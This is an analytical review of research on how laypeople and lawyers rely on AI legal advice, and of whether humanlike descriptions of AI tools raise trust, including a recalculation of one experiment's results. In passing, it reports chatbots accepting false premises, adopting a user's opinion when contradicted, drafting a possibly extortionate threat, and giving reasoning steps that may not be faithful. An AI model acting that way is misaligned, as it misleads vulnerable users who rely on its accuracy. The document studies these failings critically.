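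Someone who thinks they have a defence may contest the ticket, while someone who has only mitigation may do better to admit the offence. Both answers recommended seeing a solicitor. But a layperson comparing them could easily prefer the one that fits the question neatly to the one that starts with whether the man was really driving. Even the lawyer was guessing, since section 5(1)(a) of another statute, the Road Traffic Act 1988, concerns driving with too much alcohol. The safest reply would have been to ask for the exact wording of the ticket.

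The model made a similar mistake in a case about a fence. The user wrote that the council had refused planning permission because of the fence's colour and material, and the model advised the user to comply. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, so these examples do not show that participants generally preferred the worse advice, and we cannot calculate an over-reliance rate from the results. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might well correct the statute. For both reasons, the experiments are better evidence of what laypeople find convincing than of what chatbots get wrong.

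### When a judge and an AI disagree

In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence as well as the verdict. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) had Japanese participants read about a killing and conflicting recommendations from a judge and an AI, one for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. Participants then marked their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

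In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband. Some participants read that he had regularly beaten her, and others that she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to leave home. Watamura and colleagues expected participants to side with the human judge when there were mitigating circumstances, since people tend to think AI lacks empathy.

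Average ratings differed greatly with the circumstances, from 3.43 for the abused wife to 5.20 for the other wife, and from 3.64 for one son to 5.98 for the other. Which adviser recommended prison made no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.75 and p = 0.10).

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred equally to the judge and the AI, but the design cannot show that they deferred to either. Suppose the judge's recommendation moves a rating by *J* points and the AI's moves it by *A*. Because the two always disagree, the difference between the groups is

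*difference = 2 × (J − A)*

The difference between the two advisers' effects is zero if both move people by three points, and also if everyone ignores both. A comparison group that received no recommendation would have distinguished these cases. The researchers also excluded more than half of each sample for failing questions about the story, leaving 787 and 860 people. Still, the results suggest that participants had no strong preference for the human judge, even in cases that seemed to call for sympathy.

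### Public attitudes and the effect of warnings

People recognise many of the risks when surveyed about them. Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. Participants read about a landlord and a tenant who each consult an AI about their dispute before the case goes to an AI mediator. When asked whether the benefits of AI for legal advice outweigh its risks, they gave an average rating of 3.29 out of 5, which is slightly positive. The rating for mediation was almost the same.

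Participants who named risks in their own words most often mentioned AI errors, followed by gaps in what the AI knows and the lack of a human element. The main benefits they saw were help with procedures and documents, and savings in time and money. One said that AI "facilitates legal access for people who cannot afford a lawyer". Another noticed that if a user tells the AI it is wrong, "it often adopts this opinion".

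People who believed that AI gives fair, unbiased recommendations were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks. Neither self-rated knowledge of AI nor frequency of use was significantly related to this view. All the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation, so the survey is of little use for predicting which people will trust a chatbot too much.

Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not stop people from using its advice. In *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis with more than 900 participants, 21% had already asked a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of them considered the advice credible and acted on it. This measures reliance more directly than a confidence rating does, but it depends on participants' memory and doesn't establish whether the advice was right.

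The thesis also tested whether a message shown beforehand changes how people respond. Participants were randomly assigned to see a weak, medium or strong warning, a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, or no message. They then read a legal scenario and asked a chatbot about it. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust or reliance, though the stronger ones may have had a modest effect. The bar-exam claim did not significantly raise trust.

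The thesis may have missed small effects. If its five groups had about 180 people each, a comparison between two of them had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.3, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. But if a warning's effect is so small that only a much larger study could detect it, the warning is unlikely to protect many users.

### What people do when the advice is wrong

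None of these four studies put a deliberate error in legal advice and measured how many people accepted it. Researchers have done this in other fields, with discouraging results.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people carried out workplace security tasks with the help of a chatbot. For some, the chatbot gave bad advice, such as disabling the screen lock while working from home. Participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice. Four participants completed the task despite rating their trust in the chatbot as very low. The chatbot meant to give good advice also made some unplanned errors, and the people who received them did not question them.

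*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who received correct and incorrect chatbot answers during an information search. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so general trust did not help them tell good answers from bad ones.

Experience is unlikely to correct laypeople's misplaced trust in legal advice. They get feedback as slowly as lawyers do, and most have too few disputes to learn which kinds of answer tend to fail.

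### Why people without a lawyer are in a different position

In American state courts, about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Many of these people cannot afford one, so a chatbot may be the only adviser available before a hearing.

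Laypeople seldom report checking the legal advice AI gives them. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 Reddit posts in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. More than three-quarters had used it to draft documents. Only 17.3% mentioned checking the output themselves, and 19.6% asked other Reddit users to assess it while there was still time to change course. Some people may have checked without mentioning it, so the actual rates may be higher.

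Even the 17.3% includes some weak checks. Fifteen posts, more than half of that group, described comparing answers from several AI models. Such comparisons can reveal a random error, but two models may both repeat a false assumption in the question, and neither is an independent source of law.

When people ask others online about legal advice from AI, those best able to find a mistake are the least likely to see the post. Posts in the technology forums drew an average of 38.4 reactions, but most of these did not discuss the law, and supportive reactions outnumbered sceptical ones. Posts in the legal forums drew an average of only 2.5 reactions, though about two-thirds of these discussed the substance of the problem.

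A layperson may also get a worse answer than a lawyer using the same tool, because a lawyer knows which facts to include. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites an experiment in which laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, without knowing who had written each one. The paper also cites tests in which language models filled in missing details with assumptions 41.1% of the time. Those tests did not use legal questions, and they date from 2025, so the figure may not hold for current models. But if a user leaves out a second lease or an old conviction, the model's answer can't account for it unless the model prompts the user for that information.

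In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal help into conversations and used them to test 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. Of the replies, 58.4% contained advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave such advice more often. Only 61.5% of replies included a clear recommendation to contact a lawyer or legal aid organisation. Referrals of any kind became less common after the first message, when the user may be closer to acting.

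Four attorneys then reviewed ten conversations each. The chatbots had not asked people injured in car crashes about neurological symptoms, which laypeople often overlook when they have broken bones. They told homeowners who asked how to stop a foreclosure sale to consider steps such as bankruptcy, but did not raise whether the homeowners could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it themselves. One chatbot drafted a threat to report an insurer to the regulator, which an attorney warned might count as extortion. These weaknesses are more in how the chatbots interviewed users than in their legal research, so a database of genuine cases would not fix them.

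The panel had only four attorneys, and they may be inclined to rate their own profession's methods highly. They had also read the court decisions behind the conversations, so they knew what had gone wrong for the original clients. Some of the faults came from small or older models, though the foreclosure example included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026.

Lawyers and laypeople also face different risks. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing may pay a penalty, and the client may have a claim against the lawyer. A self-represented litigant who follows bad advice can lose a home, money or the right to stay in the country, and usually has no adviser to hold responsible. In immigration cases, a user may also reveal an expired visa or a past deportation to a company that isn't bound by a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. Several of the chatbots asked for such information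 directly.

The studies described here do not show that laypeople are more gullible than lawyers, because none gave both groups the same flawed legal advice. Laypeople could be just as sceptical as lawyers and still accept more errors because they have fewer ways to find them.

### Whether any AI help beats none

Supporters of legal chatbots often argue that imperfect help is better than no help. This is true of some problems and false of others, depending on what a mistake would cost. Suppose good advice would gain a person *G*, bad advice would cost them *L*, and doing nothing would leave them where they are. If *q* is the chance that the advice is good, following it is better than doing nothing when

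*q × G > (1 − q) × L*

which is the same as

*q > L ÷ (G + L)*

A tenant whose landlord has kept a $1,000 deposit might recover it with a demand letter, and a bad letter would waste perhaps $50 of the tenant's time. A chatbot's advice to send one is therefore worth following even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Advice to withhold $500 of rent until the landlord makes repairs would need to be right more than 95% of the time if a mistake led to an eviction costing $10,000. Both answers may sound equally sure, and a layperson may not realise that the second is far riskier.

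Some evidence supports the optimists. In one post collected by Owens and colleagues, a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving an AI-drafted letter that cited the law. Several other users wrote that a formal letter had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. However, people with good results may be more likely to post about them, and the benefit seems to shrink when the other side has a lawyer. Half of the users facing a person without a lawyer described a favourable outcome, compared with 26% of those facing a person with one.

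Court data are harder to interpret. Besides the higher dismissal rate reported earlier, Cohen-Sasson found that AI-flagged complaints had more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words against 4.4 for other complaints by self-represented litigants. The AI-flagged complaints had a win rate of 6.4%, against 8.4% for the others, but the first figure rests on only 47 judgments, or about three wins, so the difference could easily be due to chance. More importantly, both groups had filed complaints, so the comparison leaves out the people the argument is about, those who would never have filed without AI.

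Cohen-Sasson points out that AI could help self-represented plaintiffs even if it doesn't make the average claim more likely to succeed. Their filings rose from about 4,150 to 6,420 a quarter after ChatGPT's release. If the same small share of them win, about 55% more people win. Others may value simply having a court hear their complaint. But losses rise in the same proportion, and a person who loses may have spent months on the case and be unable to bring the claim again.

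It is also uncertain how much of the increase comes from people who could not afford a lawyer. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver still rose, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, but the number who could pay the fee grew faster.

The argument also depends on the assumption that people would get no help without AI, but a tenant who lives near a free legal clinic might otherwise see a lawyer. The attorneys in the study by Escher and colleagues worried that a chatbot offering readily to draft documents would discourage people from looking for a lawyer. That could leave someone worse off even if all the advice were correct. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Researchers could find out by randomly offering people with similar disputes a chatbot, a referral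 to a clinic or neither, and comparing the results of their cases.

Until someone runs such a trial, the case for AI help is strongest where the goal is clear, the procedure is simple and mistakes are easy to undo. Escher and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of legal chatbots, mention specialised tools for clearing criminal records as one possible example. A general chatbot's advice on an immigration application is much harder to defend, because a single wrong answer can alert officials who may deport the applicant.

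## What humanlike framing is and why it might raise reliance

Humanlike framing means presenting a tool in terms that fit a person. People often form an impression of a legal tool before using it, based on its name or how a company, colleague or journalist describes it. Critics think humanlike terms lead people to rely on software too much. Defenders reply that these terms are familiar and often useful, and that technical wording also causes misunderstandings.

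### Describing a tool as human and seeing it as human

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "anthropomorphization", in which a writer or designer gives a product human features or describes it in human words, from "anthropomorphism", in which a person attributes human qualities to it. Either can happen without the other, since readers may not take human terms literally and may see software as human even when no writer has encouraged them to. The critics' argument holds only if anthropomorphization causes anthropomorphism, so counting the human words in advertisements cannot show whether they are right.

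Writers do not always mean humanlike descriptions literally. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) cites a study of news websites that distinguished "anthropomorphism of convenience", which describes a system's behaviour in non-technical terms, from actually attributing thought and feeling to the system. A partner who says the contract-review tool "didn't like" a clause is probably speaking for convenience, but a new trainee may not realise this.

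Inie and colleagues also distinguish description from design. A company might describe its product plainly while the product's answers begin "I've reviewed your lease". In the British study of laypeople, the GPT-4o replies that opened with "As a lawyer" were part of the design because the model produced those words. A law firm can rewrite the description in its own training manual, but only the maker can change most of a tool's design. Evidence about one may not apply to the other. For example, an experiment showing that a friendly voice raises trust would not show that describing the tool with a job title does.

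### Kinds of humanlike language

Inie and colleagues sort humanlike descriptions into four kinds, which the sentences below apply to legal tools. The biological example is close to their wording for JurisDecide, a fictional product for trial lawyers.

| Kind | Humanlike sentence | Plain rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | It understands your lease and knows New York law. | It compares the text of your lease with a database of New York statutes and cases. |
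| Agent | It monitors your cases and chooses the best precedents. | You can use it to set deadline reminders and to rank precedents by similarity to your facts. |
| Biological metaphor | Its digital brain digests precedent and case law. | Its algorithms process precedent and case law. |
| Communicator | Ask it about your dispute and it will tell you where you stand. | Enter the facts of your dispute and it will generate text about the relevant law. |

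The kinds overlap. A tool that "decides" is both a thinker and an agent.

Replacing "digital brain" with "algorithms" changes little except the tone, but rewriting "understands your lease" in plain words adds information. "Understands" could mean that the software extracts dates, summarises the document or compares its clauses with a standard form, and the writer has to find out which before rewriting it. Readers might make better decisions with the plain wording because it tells them more, not because it sounds less human. An experiment has to give readers of both versions the same information to separate these explanations.

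*Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a later list by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, which has eight kinds of humanlike description. The additions include emotions, human roles such as "tutor" or "assistant", and names and pronouns. The list also has suggested rewrites, such as replacing "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT".

Many legal products use humanlike framing. Of those in the survey of federal judges, Harvey and Vincent AI have men's first names, while CoCounsel and Protégé have names that suggest a role. Co-counsel is a lawyer who shares responsibility for a case, and a protégé is someone whose work a more senior person guides. If names affect how carefully users check a tool's output, these two might do so in opposite directions. Some companies have gone further with "robot lawyer" claims, and regulators have acted against some of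 these.

### Hard cases

Many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this double meaning innocent when it is just the ordinary flexibility of language, and strategic when speakers benefit from the everyday meaning but can fall back on the technical one. In their view, it can be strategic even if the speaker does not intend to deceive. For example, a vendor might advertise an "agent" that handles document requests and, when it misses a deadline, explain that an agent is only a program that calls a language model in a loop. A practical way to test a doubtful term is to ask whether it leads readers to expect something of the tool that the technical definition does not support.

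"Neural network" mostly passes this test. The term began as a comparison with the brain but is now the standard name for a type of program, and few readers will expect a tool to have a mind because of it. Inie and colleagues still counted it as a biological metaphor and used "weighted networks" in their plain descriptions.

**"Hallucination"** is a harder case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Mills and Angell that a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, while a language model that produces a false statement need not perceive anything. The word can suggest that the model normally sees the facts and has briefly lost touch with them, but a model answering without looking up sources produces invented citations and correct ones by the same process. The proposed replacements, which include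 "mirage", "confabulation" and "bullshit", are also metaphors. Although "hallucination" is a humanlike term, it is unflattering, so it may make readers more careful.

**"Reasoning model"** is a clear technical term for a model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. LaCroix and colleagues trace the usage to a paper by Wei and colleagues, who put "Elicits Reasoning" in their title but left open whether the network was actually reasoning. The word may fairly describe what the steps achieve, but readers may also take the steps to be the model's real grounds for its answer. Freire and colleagues warn that the steps are not necessarily a faithful account of how the model produced the answer. A lawyer who reads the steps like a trainee's research notes may feel that they have checked the answer, even though they have only read more output from the same tool.

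**"Recommends"** is borderline even for researchers who try to avoid human terms. When Inie and colleagues removed words implying thought from a description of a budgeting app, they replaced "identify ways to save money" with "provide suggestions", which they admit still treats the app as an agent. "The tool recommends settling for $40,000" is reasonable shorthand if the software produces that figure from past cases. But it misleads a client who thinks someone has weighed the client's need for money now against the stress of a trial.

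Describing a tool in technical terms but giving it a person's name is still humanlike framing, though a weaker form. Inie and colleagues invented a jury tool called Judy. In one version of the description, trial transcripts go to "Judy's brain", and in the other they go to "Judy's CPU". Both versions use the name, so the experiment compared a more humanlike description with a less humanlike one and cannot show the effect of the name itself.

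### The argument that human terms cause over-reliance

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Human terms lead readers to credit a tool with understanding.
2. Readers who credit a tool with understanding trust it more.
3. People who trust a tool more rely on it more.
4. The added reliance is more than the tool's accuracy warrants.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs humanlike names such as "UNDERSTAND". Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote his advice to call the part "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the criticism to tests named after the skill that researchers hope to measure. A high score on a "reading" test led to headlines about computers reading better than people. Similarly, a claim that a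 model passed the bar exam invites people to assume that it can practise law.

Bender and Inie argue that AI companies set the terms of the public debate, and that these terms promote "misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". They cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". In *Mirages* (2023), Abercrombie and colleagues warn that chatbots designed to seem highly humanlike can lead people to trust false output.

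Shanahan (2022) makes the most careful version of the case in *Talking About Large Language Models*. Shanahan accepts that saying a phone "thinks" it is in the car park does no harm, because nobody takes it seriously enough to reason with the phone. Language models are different because their output is so humanlike that people can forget they are using shorthand. A person answering a geography question knows that someone else is asking, and can check the answer by looking at a map or consulting another person. A basic language model only continues a sequence of words in a statistically likely way. Shanahan does not claim that AI could never deserve words like "belief". The argument also applies less well to a legal tool that compares each citation with a database before showing it, because saying that the tool "checked" the citation is close to literally true.

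In law, the argument is strongest when it is about which errors people expect. A junior lawyer who cites a case and describes its holding has almost certainly found and read something. One who writes a clear, well-organised memo has usually taken similar care over the research. Experience with people makes these inferences reasonable, but calling software an "associate" invites users to apply them to the software, where they may fail. In the *Mata* case, Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case it had cited was real, a question a lawyer might sensibly ask a colleague.

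Critics also argue that humanlike wording obscures responsibility, which it could do even if it had no effect on reliance. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that responsibility looks less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured and tested a model with known limitations. Similarly, "the AI invented a case" leaves out the lawyer who filed it.

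### Where each premise could fail

**Human terms may not change what readers believe.** *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the first premise. Its 815 American participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered again. In the four main groups, the articles explained either language models or recommendation systems, in human or plain terms. For example, the human version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

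Hou and colleagues compared the changes in opinion on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether AI will match human doctors. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors supported no effect of wording on 12 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they supported no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

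This is a serious problem for the claim that a few human verbs transform people's view of AI. But none of the questions were about whether the system understands anything, so the study tests the premise only indirectly. Its check that a single reading session could change opinions at all was also only partly successful. A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and there was clear evidence of a change on only two of the 13 measures: AI's effect on society and the value of safety testing. Since those articles did not clearly shift the other measures, it is less surprising that a change of wording did not. Hou and colleagues add that repeated exposure might have more effect. This is relevant to lawyers, who may see a product's name every working day.

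**Seeming human may not make a tool seem trustworthy.** People know that human advisers get tired, have biases and charge for their time. Describing a tool in human terms can also sound like overselling. Inie and colleagues suggest that strained biological metaphors may cause mistrust, and they found no overall increase in trust from human terms in their experiment. Aydin and Malle's participants did trust a human legal adviser more than an AI one, but few lawyers will believe that an "AI associate" is a person, so that result may not apply to AI tools described in human terms.

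The effect on reliance probably depends on which human quality people see in the tool. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with more emotion or feeling were slightly less likely to do so. If these links are causal, describing a tool as knowledgeable would raise reliance and describing it as caring might lower it. But the study did not experimentally change people's beliefs, and good answers from ChatGPT may have made people both more impressed by it and more willing to follow it.

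**A rise in trust may barely change behaviour.** Trust and reliance often come apart, as earlier experiments showed, and effects shrink as they pass through several imperfect links. In a simple model, with everything measured in standard deviations,

*effect on reliance = effect on perceived understanding × link from understanding to trust × link from trust to reliance*

Suppose a human description raises perceived understanding by 0.3, and the two links are 0.5 and 0.4. The effect on reliance would then be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

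This calculation covers only effects that work through trust, but a job title might also affect behaviour directly. A lawyer used to delegating research to associates might hand the same work to an "AI associate" out of habit, without trusting the software any more. The critics' conclusion could therefore be true even if their explanation is wrong.

**More reliance may be an improvement.** Suppose a tool gives 90 right answers and ten wrong ones. With a plain description, a lawyer accepts 70 of the right answers and five of the wrong ones. With a humanlike description, the lawyer accepts 80 of the right answers and six of the wrong ones. Over-reliance (the share of wrong answers accepted) rises from 50% to 60%, but under-reliance (the share of right answers rejected) falls from 22% to 11%. The lawyer is worse off only if accepting one more wrong answer does more harm than rejecting ten right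 ones. It might well do that much harm in a court filing, but probably not in early research that someone will check later. The fourth premise therefore needs evidence about the task and the tool as well as the wording.

### The case for human terms

Human terms are often the quickest way to say something useful about complicated software. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that it is easier to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by describing its hardware. A lawyer who hears that a tool "thinks this is a commercial lease" knows to tell it that the tenant lives there. A description of word probabilities would be more accurate but much less helpful. Even *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), which warns against treating language models as minds, accepts that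 human terms are natural and sometimes useful in conversation.

Some human terms may also be partly accurate. Freire and colleagues describe research by Li and colleagues, who trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. "It only predicts the next move" is therefore an incomplete description of the model, although the result does not prove that the model understood Othello as a person does. Freire and colleagues are generally critical of humanlike language, but they accept mental terms as shorthand when the writer makes their scope clear.

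Plain wording can also mislead people. One participant in Inie and colleagues' experiment preferred the plain description of JurisDecide because it "doesn't use neural networks" and so would probably be more accurate. But "weighted networks" in that description was the researchers' substitute for "neural networks". Another participant would trust a plainly described email tool with their data "more than any AI", without realising that the tool was AI.

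Comparing AI tools to machines or institutions carries a particular risk in law. Freire and colleagues discuss a proposal to compare language models to a library instead of a "junior scientist", because a library suggests stored human knowledge and not independent understanding. But language models can invent cases, which the library comparison does not suggest. Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, and the State Farm lawyer thought her platform was connected to Westlaw. Neither mistake involved thinking of the software as a person. Both lawyers might have been more careful if someone had described it as an eager trainee who sometimes makes things up.

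Defenders can also argue that calling a tool a junior colleague encourages supervision. Law firms already have routines for reviewing juniors' work, and some bar guidance likens AI to an assistant for whom the lawyer remains responsible. This is a reasonable hope, but the court records in *Mata* and *Withers* give reason to doubt it. In both cases, lawyers approved filings without checking a human colleague's research.

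The supervision argument also applies only to people who supervise lawyers. A tenant has no practice reviewing an associate's memo and is used to thinking of any lawyer as the expert, so the same title could lead a partner to check the work but a tenant to follow it.

### Results that would count against each side

The kind of experiment outlined earlier, with randomly assigned descriptions and planted errors, could produce evidence against either side. The results would count against the critics if people who read the human description accepted no more errors than the others, in a study large enough to detect a difference that matters, or if the description mainly increased acceptance of correct statements. They would count against the defenders if the human description increased acceptance of errors without a worthwhile gain in correct answers, or if lawyers told that a "junior colleague"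 wrote a memo opened no more of its sources than lawyers told that software wrote it.

Such an experiment would need many participants. If 40% of people who read the plain description accept a planted error, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% would take about 385 people in each group, and the same chance of detecting a rise to 45% would take about 1,530 in each.

Researchers would also need to analyse lawyers and laypeople separately. If the title "associate" led lawyers to check the tool's output more and laypeople to check it less, the two effects could cancel out in a combined average, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the title made no difference.

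## An experiment on humanlike product descriptions, including two legal tools

Inie and colleagues wrote their four kinds of humanlike language into short advertisements for imaginary products, two of which were legal tools, and asked members of the public which products they would trust. On average, the wording made almost no difference. The paper reports an effect for the legal tools, but it disappears once we account for how many people saw each version.

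### Sixteen invented products

The products came in eight pairs with similar uses, such as two drones or two shopping apps. Inie and colleagues wrote two descriptions of each product, both under 80 words. The humanlike description contained four or five human terms, and the plain one had other words in their place. For example, MonAI Maker, a personal finance app, "learns" what its user is likely to spend money on in the humanlike description and "classifies" it in the plain one.

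The 954 participants came mostly from South Africa and the UK, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each saw all eight pairs of products. In every pair, the survey software randomly chose one product to show with its humanlike description and showed the other with its plain one. For the question about personal trust, participants had to pick the product they would be more likely to trust as a user. For a second question, they had to pick the one they thought would give its users better output. Inie and colleagues forced a choice because people find it easier to compare two unfamiliar things than to judge one alone.

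In the survey's first round, 333 people answered both questions. In the second, 307 people answered only the question about personal trust and 314 answered only the one about output. Inie and colleagues also swapped the kinds of language between products in the second round, so the legal tools, for example, went from biological metaphors to words about communication. The swap helps show whether an effect comes from the words or the product.

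Participants chose the humanlike product in 2,544 of 4,985 personal-trust choices, or 51.0% (p = 0.14), and in 50.9% of choices about better output. The true share for personal trust probably lies between 49.6% and 52.4%, which means that humanlike wording changed a product's chance of being chosen by between −1 and +5 percentage points. This is good evidence against a large average effect on first impressions.

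A product's function could matter far more than the wording of its description. Four out of five participants preferred Shoppr, which plans meals and orders groceries, to WardrobEase, which reorders socks and jeans, and the wording barely changed this.

### Judy and JurisDecide

Judy gives jurors information about the law and earlier trials, and JurisDecide does something similar for lawyers. The first-round descriptions, quoted earlier, mentioned a brain in the humanlike versions and a CPU or algorithms in the plain ones. Judy's humanlike description also mentioned "digital neurons" that "digest all data".

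In the second round, Judy "can tell the jury about complex law" in the humanlike description and "can produce text for the jury" on the subject in the plain one. Lawyers could use JurisDecide "to speak to and debate their own decision-making processes" in the humanlike description, or "to input speech and think out loud" about them in the plain one. The two JurisDecide descriptions differ in meaning as well as tone, because "debate" suggests that the software will argue back.

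Inie and colleagues report that people preferred the plain description of Judy, a tool for jurors, but the humanlike description of JurisDecide, a tool for lawyers, with a p-value of 0.003 for both rounds combined. If this were right, humanlike terms would put people off a tool for jurors and attract them to one for lawyers.

The paper's counts suggest a simpler explanation. The recalculation below is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's reported choice counts for personal trust. Everyone who saw the humanlike Judy also saw the plain JurisDecide and had to choose one of them, so adding the number of people who chose each gives the number who saw that pairing.

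| What participants saw | People | Chose Judy | Chose JurisDecide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike Judy, plain JurisDecide | 274 | 128 (46.7%) | 146 (53.3%) |
| Plain Judy, humanlike JurisDecide | 346 | 173 (50.0%) | 173 (50.0%) |

Both products did slightly worse with the humanlike description, by 3.3 points. The gaps are the same because a vote for one product is a vote against the other, so this is a single comparison. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

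The reported effect comes from the unequal groups. Of all participants, 56% saw the humanlike version of JurisDecide, so we would expect about 56% of the people who chose JurisDecide to have seen that version even if nobody cared about the wording. The actual figure was 54% of 319 people, so this majority is not evidence of a preference for the humanlike version. Likewise, 57% of those who chose Judy had seen its plain version, compared with 56% of all participants. The paper's test compared the people who chose each product with each other and did not account for how many people had seen each version. Running that test on the counts reproduces the published result almost exactly.

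If the software had given the two pairings equal odds, 620 people would split as unevenly as 274 and 346 only about four times in 1,000, so the odds may not have been equal. Unequal odds are not a problem if the assignment was still random and the analysis compares percentages within each group. The output question provides a check on the method, because the same people answered both questions in the first round, and both sets of answers imply groups of 138 and 177. The wording also made little difference to the answers about output. Over the two rounds, 50.0% chose Judy when its description was humanlike and 51.4% when it was plain.

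The legal pair therefore provides no evidence that human terms raise or lower trust, but a moderate effect is still possible. With groups of this size, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

### Exceptions by product, language and age

The same recalculation works for the other seven pairs. The table shows how often people chose the first product in each pair when its description was humanlike and when it was plain, with both rounds combined.

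| Pair (first product) | Humanlike | Plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (re-Commender) | 70.1% | 57.9% | +12.2 |
| Personal assistants (MonAI Maker) | 65.9% | 54.5% | +11.4 |
| Shopping (WardrobEase) | 20.9% | 19.2% | +1.7 |
| Health (MindHealth) | 48.4% | 48.3% | +0.1 |
| Vehicles (HaulIT) | 57.9% | 58.1% | −0.1 |
| Tutors (Lingua) | 51.0% | 51.6% | −0.6 |
| Legal (Judy) | 46.7% | 50.0% | −3.3 |
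| Drones (AquaSentinel) | 43.5% | 50.7% | −7.2 |

Inie and colleagues also found the preferences for humanlike recommendation apps and personal assistants, and these survive the recalculation. They need some caution because of the number of tests. If there were no real effects, each test would still have a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests would be

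*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%*

A common correction for multiple tests is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. For eight product pairs, this gives a threshold of about 0.006. Both results fall below it, with p-values of about 0.001 and 0.004, but the result for the drones does not. On the output question, the two gaps shrink to 9 and 2 points, so human terms seem to have increased people's comfort with these apps more than their expectations of accuracy.

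The products in those two pairs pick restaurants and investments, manage personal finances and answer emails. A chatbot that helps a tenant with an eviction notice may have more in common with these apps than with a system for juries. If so, the result for Judy could understate how much human terms affect people who use AI for their own disputes, but nobody has tested this.

The effect depended more on the product than on the kind of humanlike language. In the first round, descriptions that presented a product as a thinker, with words such as "understands", received 56.5% of choices, but only the recommendation apps and personal assistants were described this way. When Inie and colleagues moved the thinker words to tutors and shopping apps, the share fell to 49.8%. The recommendation apps and personal assistants were now described with words that presented them as agents, and these descriptions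 still received 55.0% of choices.

Age was the only participant characteristic with a significant overall link to preferences, and only barely (p = 0.048). People aged 61 to 65 chose the humanlike product 67.5% of the time. The p-value for this group is below 0.001, which would survive a correction for all 66 tests in the paper's age tables. But only 15 people made the group's 120 choices, and the test treats those choices as independent, although someone who likes a chatty style may choose it all eight times. People over 65 chose the humanlike product 61% of the time in the first round and 40% in the second. Inie and colleagues call the study exploratory and draw no general conclusion about these older groups, which seems right.

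### The reasons people gave

Participants could explain their choices in a comment box, and more than 450 of them left about 3,000 comments. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) groups these comments by line of reasoning. Many people chose the product they would find more useful. Others disliked both products. One wrote, "I wouldn't actually trust either but the one I chose is the less offensive", but the study still counted this answer as trust because participants had to choose one of the two.

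Participants who commented on the legal pair often discussed who would use the tool. One man trusted JurisDecide more because lawyers "would be able to understand and fact check" its output, whereas a juror "wouldn't even know how to question the response". Another participant thought a jury could do with "as much objective help as it can get", and a third wanted to keep AI out of justice altogether. People who reason like this will probably choose the same tool whichever description mentions a brain. A few people did respond to how human a tool seemed, including one who preferred an app because it "feels more like a human".

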